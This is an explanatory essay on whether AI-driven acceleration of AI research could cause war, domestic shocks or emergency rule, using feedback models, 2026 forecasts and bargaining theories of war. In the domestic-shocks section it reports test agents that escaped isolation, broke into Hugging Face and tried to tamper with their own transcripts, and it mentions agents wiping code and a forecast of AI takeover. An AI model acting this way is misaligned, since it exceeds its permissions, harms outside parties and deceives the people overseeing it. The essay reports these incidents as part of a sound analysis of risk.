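# Could Accelerating AI Cause a Period of Extreme Instability, and How Would Governments Respond?

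## What is the claim, and what would count as extreme instability?

AI now does part of the work of developing AI. Some researchers, forecasters and officials expect this to speed up progress so much within a few years that the balance of power between states could change before governments can adjust. They fear war, upheaval at home, and governments taking control of the technology by emergency decree. Others think that progress will stay gradual, or that states would adjust even to a sudden change without fighting.

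The best-known statement of the alarming view is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected AI to match human experts around 2027 and to far surpass them soon afterwards, because AI would by then be doing AI research. He expected vast numbers of automated scientists to work on weapons too, and thought they might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrated the effect of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition some 20 to 30 years ahead had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress became very fast.

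His forecast of an exceptionally volatile period follows from this. Whoever was behind would have a short time to disable the leader's data centres before the gap became permanent. The leader would know this, so both would have reasons to strike first. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States and its allies would enter this period about two years ahead, with time for safety work and for offering China terms. He argued that a two-month lead would leave no margin for caution. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the Gulf War doesn't show whether any technological lead could free a state from fear of a nuclear-armed rival, which is the hardest part of the argument.

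### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for either, and authors set different thresholds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold for AGI at the level of the most competent humans, and notes that a few researchers believe AGI already exists.

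An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, producing better AI that does the research faster. This loop might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. In its most advanced form, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that it had not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

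A frontier laboratory is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Its most valuable possession is a set of files containing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it, though running many copies still takes many chips. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models), while others keep them private ("closed" models).

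A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. This requires much more than military superiority. The United States has outspent every other country on its armed forces for decades and still cannot dictate to Russia or China.

### What instability could mean

People use "instability" to mean at least three things: a higher chance of war between major powers, domestic shocks that move too fast for institutions to handle, and emergency rule that replaces normal law. Each can occur without the others. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, but American courts stayed open and voters elected a new Congress on schedule a few weeks later. In 2020 governments around the world closed schools and borders by emergency order to slow a pandemic, and no war between major powers followed.

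War between major powers is the gravest of these and the hardest to gather evidence on, because it is so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised the yearly chance of such a war from 1 percent to 3 percent. The chance of five years without one would fall only from about 95 percent to 86 percent (0.97⁵), so five years of peace would be very weak evidence about whether the danger had tripled. Better evidence would be states putting nuclear forces on higher alert, sabotaging data centres or chip factories, or drawing up plans that name AI facilities as targets, or their leaders beginning to tell each other that time is running out. This evidence would be stronger if the people involved gave AI as their reason, whereas a crisis over Taiwan with all the old causes would not count for much.

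Within a country, a warning sign would be a shock that arrives faster than institutions can respond, such as layoffs on a scale that benefit offices cannot process, or cyberattacks that shut down hospitals faster than engineers can restore them. Delay alone is weak evidence, since law trails almost every new technology. The 2026 *AI Index report*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, opens by observing that governance, evaluation and education systems are struggling to match the pace of AI. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, notes that by the time evaluators have strong evidence about a model, the frontier may already have shifted. Both reports describe lag. Extreme instability would be worse, with institutions in several sectors failing at once, and for months, at basic tasks such as paying benefits, settling bank transfers or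 keeping public order.

Emergency rule is harder to identify, because using an emergency power does not by itself displace normal law. Many legislatures have passed statutes that let a president or minister requisition goods or restrict trade in a crisis. As long as courts can review the order and the legislature can end it, the legal system is working as intended. Evidence of emergency rule would be officials acting without any basis in statute or ignoring court rulings, and governments renewing an emergency long after its cause has gone. Aschenbrenner gives a reason such rule could last. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers and police willing to obey, and a force of machines built to obey would remove that check. He was thinking chiefly of the Chinese Communist Party, but his argument could apply to any country.

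### Four questions inside one claim

Aschenbrenner's forecast combines four questions that can have different answers: whether AI progress will accelerate, whether that will shift power between states, whether states will react violently, and whether governments will seize control of the technology.

Views on acceleration differ widely, and FAS sorts the debate into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is useful in places but otherwise overhyped. The "normal technology" camp compares AI to steam or electricity and expects large effects that spread through institutions over decades. The "autonomous power" camp sees today's systems as early versions of something that may act on its own and escape human control. Estimates of timing have changed a lot. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047.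 In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Experts at a July 2025 workshop on automating AI research, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), could not agree on how likely a dramatic acceleration was. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* still lists it as a potential source of "major strategic surprise" that warrants preparation now.

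Power could shift between states even if AI progress doesn't accelerate rapidly. FAS points out that even if AI is a normal technology, some states may integrate it faster and better than others, with geopolitical effects. It is also possible that AI could advance rapidly in laboratories while the military balance hardly changes. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an opponent with superintelligence. In addition, even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production before it becomes a weapon.

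Whether states turn violent depends on what they believe as well as on the actual balance of power. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a disarming first strike might make states quick to use force in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified, so violence does not require a real shift in power. A real shift could also pass peacefully, and the same paper gives several ways AI could help keep the peace. Faster growth might ease tensions, and AI could monitor arms control agreements or help leaders avoid misjudging each other.

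An estimate of the whole claim's probability should therefore include violence that comes from mistaken fear, which multiplying along the chain leaves out. To illustrate with invented figures, if there is a 70 percent chance of acceleration, a 50 percent chance that acceleration shifts power, and a 30 percent chance that a shift leads to violence, the product is about 10 percent. If the chance of violence were 10 percent even without a shift in power, the total would be 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.10, or 17 percent. Sceptics who disprove one link weaken the claim but don't necessarily disprove it.

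Governments that believe they are in an AI race may still treat their own companies in different ways. The Trump administration believes the United States must win such a race and wants the government to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held much the same belief in 2024 but recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner expected the government to end up running AGI development. Lifland and colleagues also expect rapid acceleration, but they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A government might also seize control for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals, such as a serious accident.

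### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights private. China comes second overall and first among open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by counting the days since a public closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a stronger open model. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap in the first months of 2026 at four months. Kimi's gap and Epoch's average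 are both much closer to the two months that Aschenbrenner feared than to the two years he hoped for. But neither covers unreleased models, and benchmark scores do not measure who has the chips to run a model at scale. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

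The most detailed figures on how much AI research AI already does come from Anthropic. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, and no part of the work ran entirely without people, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Claude itself graded the roughly 15,000 tasks, drawn from internal records, on which the figure is based, so the exact share deserves some caution. An outside investigation also found that AI was speeding up research. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company and estimated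 that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with AI assistance tentatively responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot determine how large the acceleration was. Research also sped up much less than code output did. Anthropic reported that by June its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, so writing code cannot have been the only thing that held research back.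 Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

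## Could AI progress become fast enough to destabilise countries?

METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to. If AI doubled the pace only once, ten years of progress would take five, and governments could plan for that. But faster research also produces better AI, which might speed up research repeatedly. Whether that happens depends mainly on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

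### The feedback loop in numbers

A simple model of the loop uses two quantities. Software quality, S, is roughly the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Cumulative research, C, is all the effort spent on improving the software so far. The model sets S = C^r, where r measures how strongly research improves the software. It also assumes that AI does all the research, so C grows at a rate proportional to S.

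Suppose S has just doubled. C must then have grown by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the next doubling will need 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But AI now does research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long. If r is 2, the work grows by a factor of 1.41 and the doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, the work grows by a factor of 2.38 and the doubling takes 19 percent longer. If r is exactly 1, the growing difficulty cancels the growing speed, and each doubling takes the same amount of time.

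With a first doubling of six months, the model gives these times:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 71% | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 38 months |
| 1 | 100% | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 119% | 148 months |

Ten doublings multiply software quality by 1,024. They take a little over three years if r is 1.2, about as long as the European Union's AI Act took to go from proposal to law, and more than twelve years if r is 0.8. If progress is steady (r = 1), they take five years, so even without an intelligence explosion, AI could improve faster than a legislature can respond.

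### Estimates of r, and why chips matter

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on estimates of r that Ho and Whitfill made in 2025 from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and any value above 1 would mean acceleration. But the 90 percent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the third excludes values below 1, at which each doubling would take longer than the last.

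Chan and colleagues calculate from the central estimates that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation. Five weeks would then bring as much progress as a year does today. Their version of the model predicts a somewhat faster speed-up than the one above because, in their averaged estimates, twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that in the standard economic theory, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much progress because they duplicate each other's work. If they produced exactly twice as much, the same r of 1.39 would give the tenfold speed-up after about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the argument doesn't depend much on this assumption.

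It depends far more on whether the estimates of r are right. The data come from years when laboratories were adding computing power very quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. If so, r is lower than estimated. But most estimates also leave out the improvements that laboratories make to a model after its initial training, and including them would raise the estimate of r.

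Chips matter because researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that how much chips limit progress depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing. If it can do so easily, a large enough AI workforce could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. If the two have to increase together, adding AI researchers alone soon achieves almost nothing. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if it would also have done so with a constant number of human researchers, which has never happened.

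In an intermediate case, labour and chips each contribute a fixed share. Tadepalli (2026) uses such a model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power. If chips and researchers grew together in the historical data, so that an r of 1.39 reflects both, labour alone would have an r of about 0.76. Ten doublings on a fixed stock of chips would then take almost 16 years. Laboratories will keep adding chips, but an acceleration that needs new chips is limited by how fast factories can make them.

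Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues think the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. That might be necessary if small experiments reveal little about what works in frontier models. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it.

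### The case for speed

AI already does much of the routine work of AI development. It wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extending the recent trend, Chan and colleagues project that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take a human expert several months. Ord cautions that even an infinite score would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. An AI could have that and still lack abilities the test doesn't cover, such as creativity.

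Once AI reached expert level, a single company could have an automated workforce equivalent to millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier laboratories employ thousands. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it leaves no chips for paying customers. But a company could give up most of that workforce and still have far more researchers than it has now.

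Better software is only one of the possible feedback loops. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, suggest that AI could also improve the quality of chips and the capacity to produce them. These hardware loops would probably speed up progress over years, because new chip factories take years to build, whereas a laboratory can use better software almost at once. They would matter most if a shortage of chips stalled the software loop.

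In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broader claim that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if AI development continues without a collective agreement to slow down. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half likewise saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These predictions cover technology in general, including medicines, materials and machines, so much more has to go right for them to come true than for a prediction about software.

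Forecasts for the next year or two rely heavily on METR's investigation of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI alone has raised the company's rate of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think that what they call a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI that a company would choose, working alone, over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation puts its arrival in late 2027, extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and the full model, once fitted to the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

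These forecasts have changed a good deal. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. The jump came in November, and METR's report was the largest single reason for it. Forecasters should change their minds when good evidence arrives, but a forecast that moves this far on one report depends heavily on that report being right.

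METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate. It takes no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), although AI companies give it access to their models. Its tentative estimate of AI's share in the acceleration is the weak point. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7 (2^0.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. However, Tadepalli argues that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting this brings AI's share below half, which by the same arithmetic reduces AI's own contribution to a factor below 1.4. That would still be a real acceleration, but it would depend on a growing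 supply of chips.

Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold and that naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion but were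 probably approaching it.

Other forecasters have reacted in very different ways. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical.

The experts surveyed in 2023 gave AI even odds of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, while Lifland and colleagues think something similar could well happen before 2028. But the experts answered three years before METR's findings, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years, with many people now expecting it within a decade. The survey's date probably deserves less weight now than it did in 2023.

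### What could slow the loop

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on assumptions about growth that have too little support. Good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

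The feedback model already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, since that is part of what r measures, and the central estimates suggest that a growing AI workforce could more than make up for it. The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings, as Ord points out, are logarithms of a player's strength, so a linear rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same progress can look slow or explosive depending on the scale, which is also a reason to be wary of steep curves used to argue that progress is explosive.

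Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. Suppose AI did nine tenths of the research instantly, while the last tenth still went at human speed. Research would be ten times faster, and better AI could not speed it up further until it could also do the last tenth. Today's models have such gaps. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

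Sceptics have had trouble predicting which gaps in AI's abilities would last. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) replied to Aschenbrenner that language models could not reason, citing their best score of 43 percent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 percent. Less than five months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC using a large amount of computing power. Kannegieter's warning about a shortage of training data has held up better. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can now learn by making attempts and checking whether they succeed, but checking an idea in biology can take a slow and expensive experiment.

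In his own paper, Ord argues against a vertical take-off, not against every kind of intelligence explosion. In a vertical take-off, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The simple model produces this whenever r is above 1. If r is 2, the first ten doublings take just under 20 months, and all the rest fit into the next three weeks. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. He thinks that very unlikely. Designing better initial training takes months, for example, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades.

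A floor on the generation time can make a large difference. Training runs now take three months or more in some cases. If every doubling needed a fresh three-month run, ten doublings with r at 2 would take 34 months instead of 20. (They might take less, because one run could bring more than one doubling.)

But Ord also finds that growth which keeps accelerating without ever going vertical is "the default" once a model includes the generation time. In one plausible course he describes, growth rates climb as AI takes over from human researchers, settle at a very high level once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually fall as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence, for instance if neural networks turn out to be a poor design. Progress ten times faster than today's would still be hard for a government to cope with, even if growth never went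 vertical. The government also couldn't rely on early measurements to predict what was coming, since Ord shows that you can't determine whether a process will explode from its growth over a finite period.

### From the laboratory to everyone else

A better model does not change a country until people use it. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who stress that it takes time to procure and produce new technology and to work a new idea into everyday practice. A new drone needs a budget, a factory and trained crews before it affects anyone, and a new drug needs trials. Chan and colleagues accept much of this, and note that even AI superhuman in every field might not speed up technology very much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation.

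This is a strong argument against a century of technological progress in ten years. It is a weaker argument against instability, because slow adoption delays protective measures more than it delays some of the threats. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject vaccines. In computer security, attack and defence could both advance as fast as AI does. However, a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to test each software fix and find a time to switch systems off.

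### Shocks inside countries

Rapid progress could therefore disrupt a country well before it transforms the economy. AI agents, which take actions on their own, have already caused trouble that no one intended. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 of them on cybersecurity tests, where they were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. OpenAI is among the most experienced developers of such systems, and most firms that use agents will be less skilled at controlling them.

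In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become "a persistent feature of the environment". AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. Jackson also cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of agents but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

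The argument builds on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which explains why some technological systems will fail however good their safety devices are. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system's parts are also tightly connected, one failure leads to the next before anyone has understood the first. Many power grids, payment networks and hospitals were already complex and tightly connected before AI. AI agents add unpredictable behaviour, and they act faster than people can follow.

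Jackson expects most incidents to cost between millions and billions of dollars, well below the threshold of a national catastrophe. Together, they could still cancel out much of what a country gains from AI. A country can live with a chronic burden like this, as it does with road accidents and ordinary cybercrime. The burden would come closer to extreme instability if many incidents happened at once. This could happen because so many organisations rely on models from the same few companies, so a single fault or method of attack might affect thousands of them in the same week. Jackson compares the risk to fire, which can start small and spread.

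Job losses would be a different kind of shock, since they could happen even if AI worked as its makers intended. Jackson warns that displacement on a large enough scale could escalate into a violent backlash. The speed of the losses would matter as much as the total. In the spring of 2020, more than six million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefit in a single week, and many states fell far behind with payments. Those losses came quickly because government orders closed shops and restaurants within days. Employers replacing staff with AI would have to reorganise their work first, so the same number of losses would probably take months or years, unless many firms in one industry cut staff together to keep up with a competitor. Most of the jobs lost in 2020 came back when the restrictions ended, but jobs lost to AI might not.

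Any of these shocks could also damage trust. FAS lists loss of trust and long-term institutional damage among the possible consequences of AI, and expects AI to leave less time to respond when something fails. People who have seen convincing fake videos, or false accusations generated by a chatbot, may doubt an official warning in an emergency. They may also suspect that an accident was an attack.

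In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems. CrowdStrike's chief executive had to assure the public that the outage was not a cyberattack.

AI could make such accidents more common even when it isn't used in an attack. If it finds software flaws faster than organisations can safely repair them, hurried repairs may cause new failures. These might look much like a coordinated attack, and in the first hours people could wrongly blame a foreign government's AI.

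## Why would rapid AI progress make war between states more likely?

A false accusation after an outage could start a crisis, but both sides would have good reasons to settle it without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fail to do so. War destroys lives and wealth, leaving the two states with less to share, so there should be some deal that both would prefer. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a disputed territory, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Each can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of that value from a war, so any split between 40:60 and 60:40 leaves both better off than fighting.

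Rapid AI progress could worsen two problems that can lead to war. Some leaders are irrational, and some start wars because other people bear the losses, but Fearon found two convincing ways that war could also break out between rational governments that take all the losses into account. First, the governments may disagree about who would win, because each has private information that it has strong reason not to reveal. Second, they may face a commitment problem, typically because a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

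### Rivals that cannot count each other's AI

If both states in the example believe that they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from a war and refuses any smaller share. Their demands add up to 1.2, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia expected an almost certain victory, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had no good way to correct Russia's estimate, because the Russians would not have believed mere claims of strength, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

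AI could cause many such disagreements. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but progress in AI lies mostly in datasets, private code and computing clusters, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in her paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Tests of AI are also imprecise and often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues note, and outsiders can't test the models that laboratories keep to themselves. A government that demonstrated its best cyberweapon to impress a rival would show the rival which flaw to repair, so it has the same reason to keep quiet that Japan had.

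Secret break-ins add to the confusion. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, and that both sides might expect to win. In a newer paper for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that break-ins could have the opposite effect. Commanders who can't be sure their own systems are clean will hesitate to start any complex operation, and if both sides have this doubt, it could be "a mild force for peace". The effect therefore depends largely on whether commanders suspect a break-in.

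### A promise that nobody can believe

The commitment problem can cause war even if both sides agree about everything, including who would win. A small model shows how. Two states share a stake worth 1 a year. One is rising, and would win a war with probability p1 this year and a higher probability, p2, from next year on. The winner keeps the whole stake for good. The harm from fighting is cD for the declining state and cR for the rising state, measured in years of the stake. Both states value next year's stake at d times this year's, where d is the discount factor. Holding the whole stake forever is therefore worth 1/(1−d), or 10 years of the stake if d is 0.9.

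If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1−p1)/(1−d) − cD

The rising state can try to buy peace. This year it can hand over the entire stake, which is worth 1. But from next year it could get p2/(1−d) − cR by fighting, and nobody would believe a promise to settle for less than that. The most it can credibly leave to the declining state from next year on is the rest, (1−p2)/(1−d) + cR, which is worth d times as much today. No peaceful offer is good enough if

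(1−p1)/(1−d) − cD > 1 + d·[(1−p2)/(1−d) + cR]

Multiplying both sides by 1−d and collecting terms gives

d·p2 − p1 > (1−d)(cD + d·cR)

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when what the rising state could secure by force grows by more than the surplus that peace would save. Substituting this example's payoffs into Powell's condition gives the same inequality.

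With d at 0.9, a jump from p1 = 0.5 to p2 = 0.95 makes the left side 0.355. Dividing by 1−d (0.1) shows that war is rational for the declining state if the weighted costs, cD + 0.9·cR, are below about 3.6 years of the stake. If the jump is only from 0.5 to 0.6, the costs must be below 0.4 years of the stake. The table also shows what happens when the same shifts take more or less time.

| Rising state's chance of winning | Time the shift takes | War is rational if weighted costs are below |
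| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Two years, in equal yearly steps | Never rational |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | One year | 0.4 years of the stake |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | One month | 0.9 years of the stake |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | Nine years, in equal yearly steps | Never rational |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | One year | 3.6 years of the stake |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | One month | 4.2 years of the stake |

(For a shift that takes a month, the rising state can hand over only one month's stake before the balance changes, and the monthly discount factor is the twelfth root of 0.9.)

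Speed matters because a slow shift in power gives the rising state time to compensate the declining one. In the nine-year case, the rising state could give the declining state 95 percent of the stake in the first year, 90 percent in the second, and so on down to 55 percent in the ninth. The declining state would then do as well as it would by fighting, even if war did no damage to either side. When the whole shift happens at once, one year's stake is too little to make up for what the declining state will lose later. This is why an intelligence explosion worries people who would not worry about the same progress spread over a generation.

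Higher costs make war less likely. If a state's chance of winning rose from 50% to 100% within a year, war would be rational only if the weighted costs were below four years' worth of the stake. In another version of Powell's model, war destroys a fixed share of the stake. If that share is half or more, no shift in power can make war rational, however large or fast.

The destruction from a nuclear exchange would surely outweigh whatever was at stake in most disputes, which is the best reason to doubt that the United States and China would fight over AI. But leaders who believed that a rival's superintelligence would permanently end their country's independence might accept losses that no border dispute could justify. Or they might think they could avoid the worst losses by attacking in ways that fall short of war, such as sabotage.

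The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows how much advances in AI would change the odds of winning a war. The model also assumes that both sides see the shift coming. A government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction won't attack to prevent it, while one that overestimates a rival's laboratory might attack to prevent a shift that wasn't going to happen.

These models also don't explain why a rising state would start a war. In them, only the declining state has a reason to attack, because the rising one does better by waiting. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that rising states have started wars, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. One likely reason is that a rival may be able to stop their growth. Japan attacked in 1941 after the United States had cut off its oil, and a country that depended on imported chips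 for its AI could feel the same pressure.

Chips are also hard to bargain over because they are a source of power, so a state that gives them up gets a worse deal next time. Powell, building on a later model of Fearon's, shows that this need not lead to war as long as small concessions change the balance of power only a little. War can result when a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass can. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, might be such a case. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

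### Defence that looks like attack, and less time to decide

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Kreps, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains that this gets worse when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI can often be used for both. A system that finds flaws in a country's own software so engineers can fix them will also find the same flaws in a rival's. Private companies also do most of the leading AI work, for commercial reasons, and a foreign government may mistake a company's new data centre for a military project.

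Fearon doubted that a security dilemma alone explains war. It explains why states arm, but two states that fear each other can still prefer a deal to a fight. The dilemma becomes more dangerous when it leads to weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. He compared this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but each fear being shot in the back. If either state would have a 0.7 probability of winning by attacking first and 0.3 by waiting, and the two sides' combined costs of war are less than 0.4 of the value of what they are disputing, no division of it would remove both states' temptation to attack first.

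AI might create a first-strike advantage if a surprise cyberattack could blind an opponent's forces. Fearon thought that such advantages rarely cause a war alone, and usually make one more likely by shrinking the range of deals both sides would accept. He noted that even in July 1914, when Europe's leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attack, they did not reason that they had to attack because they couldn't trust the other side not to attack first.

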